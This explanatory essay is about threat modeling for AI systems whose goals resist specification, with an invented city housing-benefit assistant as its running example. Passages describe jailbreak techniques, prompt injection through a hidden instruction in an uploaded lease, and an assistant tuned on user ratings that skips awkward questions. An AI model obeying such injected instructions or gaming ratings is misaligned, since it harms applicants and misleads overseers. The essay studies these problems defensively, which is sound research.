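# Threat modeling for AI systems whose requirements cannot be fully written down

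## What a threat model is and why some AI goals cannot be fully written down

A threat model is a statement of what a system guarantees, against which threats and under which conditions, and what it does not guarantee. The idea comes from computer security. Nobody knows how to build a perfectly secure system, so security engineers state what a particular system will withstand and what it will not, and users can then judge whether it suits their purpose. AI developers have adopted the practice, but many of the goals they set for their systems, such as being helpful or avoiding harm, cannot be fully written down, and it is not obvious what a threat model for such a goal could contain.

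In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) divide a security engineer's threat model into four parts. The designer lists the guarantees, the kinds of threat against which they hold, the conditions under which they hold, and what the designer does not promise. The guarantees may concern what the system does, what it keeps confidential or how robust it is. Hall and colleagues call the things the designer does not promise negative guarantees and consider them as important as the positive ones.

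Other sources use the term more loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defense of a system. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses it to mean working out how people could plausibly misuse powerful AI, who they would be, and what a model would add to their abilities, so that the company knows at what level of capability to introduce safeguards. Both definitions describe an activity, whereas a threat model in Hall and colleagues' sense is the document that such an activity should produce.

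### A small case with all four parts

Image classifiers offer about the simplest threat model in AI. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, among them cat, ship and truck. A computer stores each color value of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. Researchers ask whether a classifier keeps its label when an attacker changes no value by more than 8 of those 255 steps, usually too little for a person to care about. The four parts are short:

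1. Guarantee: the classifier gives the altered picture its correct label. If x is the picture, y its label, f the classifier and δ the attacker's change, then f(x + δ) = y for every δ that has no entry larger than 8/255 in either direction.
2. Threat: an attacker who wants any wrong label at all and may alter every pixel up to the limit.
3. Conditions: the picture comes from the same source as the test pictures, and the attacker does not get to choose it. The attacker may know everything about the classifier but cannot modify it.
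4. Not guaranteed: anything about larger changes, other kinds of change, or pictures from elsewhere.

Writing down the threat model makes it possible for an experiment to contradict the claim of robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without a threat model such a claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute. They add that someone who fools the classifier with a change outside the stated limit has done useful research, and may have shown that the classifier is of little practical use, but has not refuted the claim.

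An exact statement can still be false of every system built so far. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 classifiers from the public ranking for this test. The most robust one correctly labels 93.6% of untouched pictures and 75.28% of pictures under attack, so the guarantee fails for about a quarter of the pictures. The best classifiers with no defense against attack correctly label 99.5% of untouched pictures.

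The pixel limit also excludes many changes an attacker could make. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but, for most pictures, a large one by any such numerical measure. The paper also discusses a favorite example in this literature, in which an attacker wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. This attacker has no reason to respect a pixel limit and could put stickers on the sign, cover it with a bag or knock it down.

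The limit also allows changes that it should exclude. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that reached 73.71% accuracy under attack, then examined the 2,629 altered pictures it got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label them. By the team's criterion, 727 of the pictures no longer fitted their original label. Some had become unrecognizable, and 39% of the 727 misled most of the human viewers into the same wrong answer as the classifier. To meet the written guarantee, a classifier would have to give all 727 their original label, which is now wrong. With only three human viewers, all from the team's own laboratory, the exact count deserves little weight, but even a handful of such pictures would establish the point. The figure 8/255 is a proxy, a measurable quantity that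 stands in for the actual goal, which was something like "a change that makes no difference to a person" and which no one has written down precisely.

Carlini and colleagues know about the mismatch but defend the limit, arguing that a classifier that fails within it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That seems right, so passing the test is a minimum requirement.

### Specifications, losses and threats

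A specification is a written statement of required behavior against which someone can check a system. Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, place it with a formula from the software engineer Michael Jackson:

E, S ⊢ R

R stands for the requirements, what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, which covers only the machine's inputs and outputs. E describes the world around the machine, and ⊢ means that R follows from E and S together. The statements in E are assumptions, conditions that must hold for a guarantee to hold. When one of them is false, a machine can fully meet its specification and still fail the requirement. Lavazza and Morasca cite the Ariane 5 disaster as an example of a mistake in E, because the developers had an inadequate description of the horizontal speeds the rocket could reach.

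Security writers usually begin with assets and attackers. An asset is anything somebody wants to protect, such as a password file or a family's savings, and an attacker is anyone who sets out to steal, damage or misuse it. Safety engineers begin with the harm they want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for analyzing how accidents happen, defines a loss as anything a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, a failed mission, a leaked record or a ruined reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. At a nuclear power plant, the loss is people's lives and the hazard is a release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on how near the city is and on the wind, which engineers can't control, so they try to prevent the release.

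The word "threat" causes the most confusion because many security writers use it only for attackers. One of several definitions that NIST collects is wider and covers any event or condition that could cause the loss of an asset. NIST's definition of a *threat source* also includes situations that accidentally trigger a weakness. In this wider sense, which suits AI systems better, a threat is any way an attacker, a user, circumstances or the system's own behavior can cause a loss.

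### Goals that escape specification

Traditional safety assurance depends on the system behaving as specified and on analysts having examined all the hazards, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). Engineers can meet both conditions in narrow fields. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) says that writing safety specifications is routine in the design of automatic controllers but becomes increasingly difficult as AI systems move into general, open-ended settings. This is partly because AI tends to be used for tasks that are hard to specify. *Safe AI* (2022) says that data-driven AI does particularly well where concise specifications are difficult or impossible to produce, as in translation.

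A goal can be easy to write down even when nobody can write down a method for reaching it. Lavazza and Morasca discuss programs that play chess and programs that diagnose tumors from scans. Nobody can write out the best move for every position or the features that mark every tumor. But the ideal requirements are clear. The chess program should win every game, and the diagnostic program should classify every tumor correctly. No program can guarantee either, so developers settle for beating the best players most of the time or matching a good physician.

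Hall and colleagues are concerned with goals that are hard to write down in the first place. They say that in the more interesting parts of both AI and security, goals are often unclear, expressed as heuristics, inherently incomplete, inherently sociotechnical or dependent on context. They do not define these terms, which are hard to tell apart unless each has a definition and an example that falls just outside it.

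A heuristic goal is one that people pursue through a measure or rule of thumb that only approximates what they want. For example, research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model past its safeguards, needs some way to tell whether an answer is harmful. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early studies searched the answer for particular strings of words. Later studies used a second language model to judge the answer, and many of those setups count anything short of a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the content is harmless. Optimizing for such a measure tends to make it a worse one, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A goal is not heuristic just because it is hard to measure. The share of pictures on which a classifier withstands every change within 8/255 has an exact definition, but computing it is usually intractable, so researchers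 run several strong attacks and report how many pictures survive. Their figure estimates a definite quantity, whereas a string search for harmful answers has no such quantity to estimate.

The written form of an incomplete goal leaves some cases undecided or in conflict. Rando and colleagues mention the general rule that a model should not produce outputs that can "harm others". Suppose a user types out a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is dangerous, but it tells the user nothing new, so the rule could be read as either forbidding or allowing it. Rando and colleagues find no universal standard for which inputs count as valid attacks. However often someone extends a rule about harm, cases keep arising that its writers had not thought of. A tax table with a missing row is different, because a clerk who knows the tax law can complete it.

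Other goals, called sociotechnical goals, cannot be captured in a technical specification because meeting them depends on people and institutions as well as on the machine. An evaluator needs only the tumor program's output and the true diagnosis to check whether it classified a tumor correctly, so correct classification is not a sociotechnical goal, even though doctors and patients are involved. Making sure that patients with tumors receive treatment in time is one. A hospital with a perfect classifier can still fail to meet this goal because a doctor distrusts the result or the waiting list is eight months long. In Jackson's terms, R now depends on statements in E about how people will behave, which are the least dependable statements in the formula.

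The meaning of a context-dependent goal changes with the setting. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that the specification for an autonomous car might contain rules for "lawful and appropriate" driving. Lawful speed can be written down even though it varies from road to road, because a map can list it. Appropriate speed past a school depends on the hour, the ice and whether a child is looking the wrong way, and no list could cover every such circumstance. The problem is harder for language models because a hospital pharmacist and someone in despair may type the same question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller, and it would be proper to tell the pharmacist but terrible to tell the other person.

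### An invented example: the housing-benefit assistant

One system can have all of these at once. Imagine a city that pays housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent, and that puts an AI assistant on its website to help residents apply. The assistant is a language model with access to the benefit rulebook. It answers questions, asks for the facts it needs and fills in the application form. A human caseworker then decides on the application. The city describes the goal in one sentence: residents should get the benefit they are owed.

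For many households, part of this task can be tested like ordinary software. When a household has one tenant, one lease and one salary, the rulebook determines an amount, and a tester can check whether the assistant gives that amount.

The other parts of the goal are harder to specify. The invented city's contractor tuned the assistant on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings at the end of each conversation. Residents give these ratings weeks before they learn what the caseworker decided, so a friendly assistant that leaves out an awkward question about savings may score better than one that asks it. That makes the goal heuristic. It is also incomplete, because the rulebook has no rule for unusual households, such as a grandmother who has her grandson from Thursday to Sunday, or two friends on one lease where the first pays the second in cash. Whether residents then receive what they are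 owed depends on caseworkers, including how they read a form that a machine has filled in, and on whether a resident who is wrongly refused knows how to appeal. A routine question such as "Does your partner still live with you?" is harmless to most applicants but possibly dangerous to a woman whose violent partner reads her phone.

None of this requires an attacker. A resident of the invented city can lose several months' rent money because of a missing rule, a hurried caseworker and a pleasant conversation, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

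In January 2025, Hall and colleagues gave the question about such systems its current form and proposed that explicit threat modeling can "embrace this incompleteness", with a document that states what is unclear, what is incomplete, and what its authors can and cannot guarantee. For the invented city, the document would have to state, among other things, that the city does not know what it owes the grandmother.

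## Whether threat modeling suits such systems

A city that admits in writing that it does not know what it owes a grandmother has been honest, but it is fair to ask what use the document is. Hall and colleagues think such documents useful because security engineers have long worked in much the same position. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There is no general specification of "secure".
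2. Security engineers get by without one. They write threat models that each apply to a particular context, and they state the limits of each model.
3. AI systems with unclear or incomplete goals are like secure systems in this respect.
4. Explicit threat models can therefore help with AI systems too.

The conclusion is modest, since a method can help without being enough. The argument is also an analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the two fields are.

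### How vague "secure" is

"Secure" has no general specification. A diary is secure if nobody else can read it, while a public land register has to be readable by everybody and changeable by very few people. Security engineers group such aims under confidentiality, integrity and availability, but systems differ in how much of each they need and against whom.

The aim can be exact within a single system, though. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who sends Bob a message m. To catch accidental errors on the line, she attaches a checksum, a number calculated from m, and Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives. An adversary, Eve, can defeat this by changing the message and calculating a new checksum. So Alice instead attaches a code, MAC(m, k), that nobody can calculate without the secret key k, which only she and Bob have. Someone without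 k then has almost no chance of altering the message and producing a matching code, and cryptographers can study this guarantee as a mathematical problem.

Specifying the context therefore removes much of the vagueness in "secure", but many AI goals stay vague even then. This difference is probably the weakest point in the analogy. In the invented case of the housing-benefit assistant, the city, the website and the rulebook are all fixed, but it is still unclear what the city owes the grandmother.

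One defense of the analogy is that security has never consisted only of cryptography. Hall and colleagues adopt a broad definition from the security engineer Ross Anderson, who considers a system secure if it stays dependable despite malice, error or mischance. For example, a caller who pretends to be a police officer might persuade a man to transfer his savings. The bank's system checks his password and carries out his order, but the bank, its regulator and perhaps a court must then decide whether he "authorized" the payment. Security engineers regularly meet such cases, which look a lot like the grandmother's. The two fields are therefore alike, although problems like the bank's make up a larger share of AI developers' work, and problems like Alice's a smaller one.

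A vague aim can also become more exact over time. Hall and colleagues use anonymization as their case study. Even after names are deleted from hospital records, someone may be able to identify patients by matching birth dates and postcodes against another list. Researchers eventually developed stricter definitions such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the published results. Nobody has yet found a similarly exact definition of "harmless".

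### Models that fit one context

*Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents (language models that carry out tasks through other software), contains a typical limited threat model. The trusted components are the hardware, the operating system, the agent's core program, standard cryptography, and the language model itself, including its weights (the numbers that training produces). The study excludes attacks on those weights, attempts to read secrets from a chip's physical behavior, floods of network traffic, and scams that bypass the agent. Readers can therefore tell that it covers an attacker who plants an instruction on a web page the agent will read, but not one who tricks an employee by telephone.

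The context matters because readers cannot rank threats from a list alone. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, makes this criticism of earlier work on threats to language models, including work by the same team. If a hospital learns only that attackers can manipulate a model's inputs, it still does not know whether the likely result is a rude reply or a wrong dose.

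Threat modeling has a mixed record, even where threat models are as explicit as they could be. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) reports that researchers have broken more than 50 defenses from leading machine-learning venues. The defenses did poorly, but the threat models were fairly useful because they let critics show that a defense failed to do what its designers had promised. Still, clear threat models have not made image classifiers robust, so "help" in the argument's conclusion has to mean something like finding out sooner that a claim is false.

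Hall and colleagues argue that a threat model is dangerous when nobody has stated its limits. This is their reply to the objection that any threat model of something as open-ended as a chatbot will oversimplify it. Something similar happened with medical devices. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) recount that US manufacturers already had a risk-management framework for safety, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they also considered cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on the AI. A reader could easily assume that so much safety work had covered attackers.

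The reply is correct but incomplete. A developer who writes no threat model still tests against something, usually whatever attacks come to mind, and this unwritten model simplifies just as much as a written one. But people can state only the limits they know about, so a complete account of what is out of scope remains an ideal. A statement of limits also helps only those who read it, and a resident of the invented city who is filling in the form late at night will not read it.

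### Safety, security and the word "threat"

Another objection is that threat modeling addresses the wrong kind of harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023; posted to a preprint archive in June 2026), a report published by the security firm Trail of Bits, distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its environment, which includes people, nature and property, while security engineers try to stop the environment, often an attacker, from harming the system. Most worries about AI concern harm that the systems do to others, so Khlaaf concludes that safety risk assessment suits AI better than threat modeling does.

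Safety in this sense requires more than doing what the makers want. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car with an ordinary requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make any road user traveling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared. A car that cuts sharply into the correct lane meets the ordinary requirement but endangers road users behind it.

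Khlaaf also criticizes particular techniques that AI developers have borrowed from security. Threat-scoring schemes such as DREAD produce subjective scores and rate individual weaknesses without examining the overall design. But Khlaaf still includes threat modeling in a wider safety assessment, because an attack is one of the things that can make a system do harm.

Safety engineers have a well-established procedure for such an assessment. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which defines safety and security much as Khlaaf does, sets it out in eight steps. For an autopilot, the engineers describe the aircraft, the weather and the crew, and write down what the autopilot should do, such as hold a given altitude. They look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. They write safety requirements to limit these hazards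 and check that the requirements cover them all. Then they specify how the autopilot will work, verify that the finished product meets the requirements, and assemble the results into an argument that the aircraft is safe enough to fly.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure in verification. They attribute all such accidents to failures in checking that the safety requirements deal with the hazards, sometimes along with mistakes in describing the environment or identifying the hazards. For example, nobody had dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software.

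So safety engineering goes wrong at the stage where people decide what could happen and what the system should do about it. AI developers who switch from threat modeling to safety risk assessment will still face the same unwritten goals. Khlaaf acknowledges that engineers also cannot quantify the failures of machine-learning systems as they can those of control equipment, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the early steps are hard for the supplier of a general-purpose model, who does not know where customers will use it. The invented city knows where it will use its assistant, so the city has to do those steps. It can also set the operating conditions in advance, as Khlaaf recommends and as carmakers do with an "operational design domain".

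Some of this dispute is about the word "threat". Khlaaf uses it for events that affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while Qi and colleagues speak of threat models for accidents as well as for attacks. The words "safety" and "security" shift from writer to writer too. Lin and colleagues separate them by intent, so that accidents belong to safety and attacks to security whichever way the harm travels. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate terms for engineers. Four incidents at the invented housing-benefit assistant show how the definitions come apart:

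| Invented incident | By direction of harm (Khlaaf) | By intent (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Because of a missing rule, the assistant leaves the grandson off the form | Safety | Safety |
| A fraudster hides an instruction in an uploaded lease, and the assistant changes other people's records | Security | Security |
| A flood at the data center takes the assistant offline on the night of a deadline | Security | Safety |
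| A user talks the assistant into explaining how to forge a lease | Safety | Security |

The definitions disagree about the flood and the forged lease, but the city has to prepare for both whatever it calls them.

Safety and security engineers reason differently, and this matters more than the labels. Safety engineers usually try to keep the average harm small over the inputs that arise in ordinary use, while security engineers try to keep the maximum harm small over all the inputs an attacker could choose. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time when an attacker can trigger it. Suppose that a certain odd phrase makes the invented assistant reveal another applicant's rent. If one conversation in a million contains the phrase and the city has 200,000 conversations a year, it can expect one leak every five years, and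 a manager might reasonably leave the problem alone. That estimate no longer holds once somebody posts the phrase on a web forum, because readers can then trigger the leak deliberately.

Khlaaf seems right about where to start. Most of what could go wrong with the housing-benefit assistant needs no attacker, so a team that begins by listing attackers will find these problems late or not at all. But the objection applies to a set of security techniques, not to the four-part statement that Hall and colleagues describe. A team can record the results of a hazard analysis in such a statement as easily as those of an attack analysis. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* likewise points to several methods for analyzing safety and security together and observes that using them doesn't require merging the two concepts.

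### Jailbreaks and unlearning

A threat model is supposed to state what counts as a successful attack and limit what an attacker may do. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ICML 2026; first version February 2025), Rando and colleagues argue that researchers who attack and defend language models cannot define a successful attack exactly and have no meaningful limit on the attacker, a problem that better wording would not solve.

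A successful jailbreak is hard to define because the word "harmful" has no formal definition. Jailbreaks also lack the natural limit on attackers that exists in research on images. A classifier should call a picture of a cat a cat, so an attacker who swaps the cat for a dog has achieved nothing. The attack is interesting only if the picture stays much the same, which gave researchers a reason to limit the size of the change. But a language model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the input, so there is no original input for the attacker to stay close to. Attackers have used role-play, strings of gibberish and very long inputs. Those who have a copy of the model can also retrain it or remove parts of it.

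This objection applies more strongly to some systems than to others. The invented city runs the assistant on its own servers, so an attacker can type anything into the chat window and upload documents but can't retrain the model, which is a meaningful limit. Success is also easier to define when the harm is an action than when it lies in the words themselves. Rando and colleagues say that the attacker's aim is often clear in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, the aim may be to make the model send an email without permission, and a tester can check whether the email was sent.

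Unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something, once had an exactly defined goal. Unlearning an item of training data meant making the model indistinguishable from one trained without it. Some methods achieve exactly this for traditional classifiers. Developers of language models now want to remove whole subjects, such as all dangerous knowledge about biological weapons or the content of the Harry Potter books. As Rando and colleagues explain, no particular set of data items corresponds to a subject. A model can learn much of the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and Wikipedia, and no clear boundary separates dangerous knowledge about viruses from the ordinary virology that a developer wants to keep.

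The attackers to consider are also stronger, because developers now present unlearning as protection against anyone, including people who have the model's weights and can retrain it. Testers cannot confirm that unlearning worked by asking the model questions, because a model that fails to produce a piece of information may still contain it.

Writing a threat model would require a developer to say which kind of unlearning they are offering, though it would not bring back the old definition. A patient who wants a hospital to remove her record from a model's training needs the kind with the exact definition. A government worried about weapons needs the other kind, and should know that nobody can yet define it precisely.

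Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their pessimism. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on classifiers, because some outputs are wrong in every context and the model should never produce them. They answer that an attacker can split a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions, so it is hard to specify which outputs to forbid. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They answer that this may be true of the average attack, but that defenses against the worst attacks have barely improved. Others hope that layers of filters around a model will make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but worry that outsiders cannot properly test a complicated system whose details are kept secret. Whether rare failures are acceptable depends on the harm. The invented city could tolerate rare rude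 replies, but not rare leaks of an applicant's new address to a violent former partner.

The most interesting reply is that the problems look vague because researchers have moved on from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues partly address this in the advice at the end of their paper. They think it is worthwhile to demonstrate a real danger even when nobody can define the harm precisely, but that researchers who want scientific understanding should choose subproblems with formal definitions. If researchers can't make progress on those, there is little hope for the vaguer ones.

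Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar position and suggested some subproblems. Researchers could test only whether a model follows explicit instructions to use slurs, which are far easier to detect than harm in general. Or they could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the user enters a hidden phrase. They would then know that a successful attack exists, and could measure how close each method comes to it.

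Schwinn and colleagues also make the main argument against narrow problems, that success on them can create a false sense of security. Image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes failed when someone altered the colors. Researchers, rather than automated attacks, discovered that putting a request in the past tense could jailbreak most of the leading language models of the time. The worry is fair, but it repeats the oversimplification objection, and the same reply applies, since a slur test misleads people only when someone reports it as a test of harmlessness.

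### Where learned systems differ from ordinary software

Hall and colleagues do not claim that the comparison with security holds everywhere, and one difference they discuss is training data. An analyst who has the source code of an ordinary program has, in principle, everything that determines its behavior. A learned model's behavior also depends on its training data, so an analyst can learn rather little from its code alone.

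Openness is harder for AI developers than for security engineers, who are used to publishing their designs on the principle that a system should withstand attackers who know how it works. An AI developer who published the training data might expose private records in it. Keeping the data secret does not fully solve the problem, because, as Qi and colleagues note, attackers have extracted long passages of training data word for word from chatbots in commercial use. Hall and colleagues discuss two further differences. AI systems are brittle, so a test with one wording may reveal little about how the system will respond to another. Publishing the metrics for judging a system is also risky, since developers can tune the system to them.

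Retraining can also invalidate a guarantee, which is easy to overlook because the program and the rulebook stay the same. If the invented city's contractor tunes the assistant again on last month's thumbs-up ratings, a guarantee that held in March may be false in April. A threat model for a learned system therefore has to include the model's version and training data among its conditions.

### When a threat model should lead

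None of these objections rules out threat models for AI systems, but they count against using one method for everything. It makes more sense to assess each guarantee separately, asking whether two informed people who read the same record of events would agree on whether the system had kept it, and whether the developer can say what an attacker or an accident could affect.

If informed people would agree on what counts as a failure, and the developer can say what an attacker could reach, a threat model can settle whether a given failure would refute the developer's claim about the system. Testing or proof is still needed to determine whether such failures occur. If either condition is not met, the threat model can only record which cases are open, who decides them and what the developer has tried.

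Another method should lead when the harm needs no attacker, or when it depends mainly on how people and offices work together. For the invented assistant, the division might look like this:

| Question | What a threat model can do | What should lead |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone with only the chat window see another applicant's data? | Settle what counts as a breach | Threat modeling |
| Could the assistant's advice harm someone? | Frame the question by naming some harms and leaving others open | Hazard analysis, then narrow tests for the named harms |
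| How often is the amount wrong for a tenant with one lease and one salary? | Record the conditions | Ordinary testing against the rulebook |
| Do residents receive the money they are owed? | Record the assumptions about caseworkers and appeals | Safety risk assessment |
| What does the city owe the grandmother? | Record that the question is open | A decision by the city council or a court |

Some dangers need more than one method. A violent partner who reads an applicant's phone is clearly an attacker, but he exploits no technical weakness and sees only what the city meant to show her. A security team looking for break-ins could easily miss him. Safety engineers who started from harm to applicants would be more likely to think of him, and the city could then use a threat model to work out what he can read on the phone and for how long.

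## Turning an unwritable goal into statements that can be checked

The invented city wants residents to get the benefit they are owed. Nobody can check a goal like that directly, so the guarantees in the city's threat model have to cover something narrower. The city could prove that its system meets one part of the goal, list the losses it wants to avoid, or measure a proxy and record how the proxy differs from the goal. Each option has a drawback, and most systems will need a mixture.

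### Proving a narrow part of the goal

The history of "anonymous" data is probably the best example of an exact property replacing a vague goal. According to Hall and colleagues, anonymization seemed to let companies and governments use their collections of private records without exposing anyone, so some organizations put "anonymized" census data, student records and Netflix viewing histories online. Latanya Sweeney then re-identified people in US medical data, and other researchers did the same with data from AOL and Netflix. Skeptics had raised doubts well before these attacks, but organizations took the risk seriously only after they saw the attacks work, when it was too late to withdraw the published data.

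Whether someone can identify a patient from a file depends on what other lists exist, including lists that appear years later, so it was a mistake to treat anonymity as a property of the file that inspection could confirm. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced, is a property of the procedure that turns private records into published results, and it holds whatever else an attacker knows.

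Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one additional person's record. A procedure M, which has to involve some randomness, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same inequality holds with D and D′ exchanged. The publisher chooses the number ε. The smaller it is, the less difference any one person's record can make.

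Suppose the invented city publishes a weekly count of applicants who say they have left a violent partner, and sets ε at 0.1. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, one woman's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. If the published figure had a 20% chance of being above 40 without her record, the chance with her record would be between 18.1% and 22.1%. A former partner who reads the figure therefore learns almost nothing about whether she is in the data.

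This makes the city's results less accurate. The standard method adds random noise, which at this ε moves the count up or down by an average of 10. That hardly affects a count of 12,000 but makes a count of 7 useless.

Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee, because their values of ε add up. After fifty weekly releases the total is 5, and e^5 is about 148. A combination of results that had a 0.5% chance without the woman's record could have a 74% chance with it. The procedure still meets its definition, but a bound that loose protects her very little. A publisher therefore has to limit the total ε as well as the ε of each release.

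Differential privacy also does not guarantee that nobody will learn anything about a person. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker took part. The guarantee does not protect the original records from a dishonest clerk, and it is weaker for groups. If a family of four are all in the data, their records together can change a probability by a factor of e^0.4, about 1.49. The definition also does not specify how small ε should be. The publisher has to decide that by making a judgment about people's interests, which mathematics cannot settle.

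Researchers never achieved perfect anonymization, and Hall and colleagues say the field now accepts that it is infeasible. The field replaced that goal with a smaller one that it could prove it had met. That seems a good trade, as long as nobody calls the smaller goal "anonymity".

Formal verification makes a similar trade for software. An engineer states a property of a program and proves that it holds for every permitted input, with a computer checking each step of the proof. This used to take too much labor for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had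 gone undetected for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library enormous numbers of machine-generated inputs and check for crashes. A proof covers every input up to a stated limit, not only those someone has run. The article lists conditions that would fit easily into a threat model: 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, each program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs mostly don't cover whether the library gives the right answer, so a library that turned every photograph into a gray square could pass.

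The conditions of such a proof deserve as much attention as the property. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a fuzz test of a formally verified version of zlib, a compression library. The test found a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, in the runtime of Lean, the underlying software on which the verified program ran. In Jackson's formula, the proof about the program S could be valid while an assumption in E, the description of its surroundings, was false.

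Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalize the code of a software kit and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not yet establish whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only the model and specification it started from. As proofs become easier to produce, they say, specification becomes the bottleneck. The two work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that the difficult part remains, but they seem right.

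### Can anyone specify harm?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes extending proof from programs to AI systems' effects on the world. Developers would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable changes. A verifier would then produce an inspectable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. This matches Jackson's formula, with the world model as E, the AI system as S and the safety specification as R.

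Whether the proposal can work for general-purpose AI depends largely on whether anyone can write R. Rando and colleagues' objections about the word "harmful" apply here too. Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aircraft accidents is also discouraging, because the problems were in the safety requirements.

A specification can prevent harm without defining it by ruling out a set of actions that includes the harmful ones, even if it also rules out some harmless ones. For example, a limit on how much insulin a pump may deliver in an hour requires no definition of health. This works well for the pump because it has only one action and its danger is well understood. No one has found a limit of this kind for a chatbot that leaves it useful. A rule against all discussion of chemistry would keep many students from getting help and still allow a cruel answer to a grieving widow.

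Making proofs easier to produce does little to change this. Anthropic's 123 libraries are impressive evidence about how much work verification takes, but "the program does not crash" was already among the easiest properties to write down. So guaranteed safety looks promising for controllers and for the ordinary software around a language model, but much less so for what the model says.

### Listing the losses to avoid

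People who disagree about what a good outcome is can often agree on which outcomes are unacceptable. A city council might argue about what a fair housing policy would be, but no member wants an eligible family evicted because of a clerical error. The method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook uses this kind of agreement. A team lists the losses, finds the hazards that could lead to them, and rewrites each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. In aviation, the loss is people's lives, a hazard is two aircraft flying too close together, and the constraint is a minimum distance between them. Controllers can measure that distance on every flight without having to define a good flight.

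Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes or components in the list of losses. "The language model gives wrong advice" is a poor entry because it leads the team to focus on the model before asking what else could produce the same result. "A household goes without money it is owed" is better because it describes the loss without assuming a cause.

A list of losses leaves out what the system is supposed to achieve. A system that does nothing avoids many losses. For example, an assistant that refused every question would never give bad advice. The remedy is to include losses caused by inaction, such as a family never receiving its money. These are harder to observe than a wrong answer because they leave no record in the system.

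The list may also be incomplete, and there is no way to test whether it is. Different people would write different lists, and a team of software engineers will probably think of stolen data before a tenant too ashamed to ask for help. Preventing one loss can also make another more likely. Asking an applicant about her partner helps the invented city calculate the right amount but may put her in danger, so even if the list forbids both losses, someone has to decide which risk to accept.

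### Using a proxy and recording its gap

A proxy at least gives a number for the positive half of the goal. Hall and colleagues point out that AI developers rely on metrics at every stage, from the first training run to the final filters, and that these metrics stand in for some real-world objective. So most developers already use proxies, but they often lack a written account of how each one can go wrong.

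Such an account should include the goal the proxy represents, who or what the measurement leaves out, at least one realistic way the proxy could rise while the goal suffers, and a slower or more expensive measurement that would reveal this. For example, a hospital that uses patient satisfaction as a proxy for good care could note that patients who died did not fill in the form, that doctors can please patients with unnecessary antibiotics, and that a yearly review of medical records would catch both problems.

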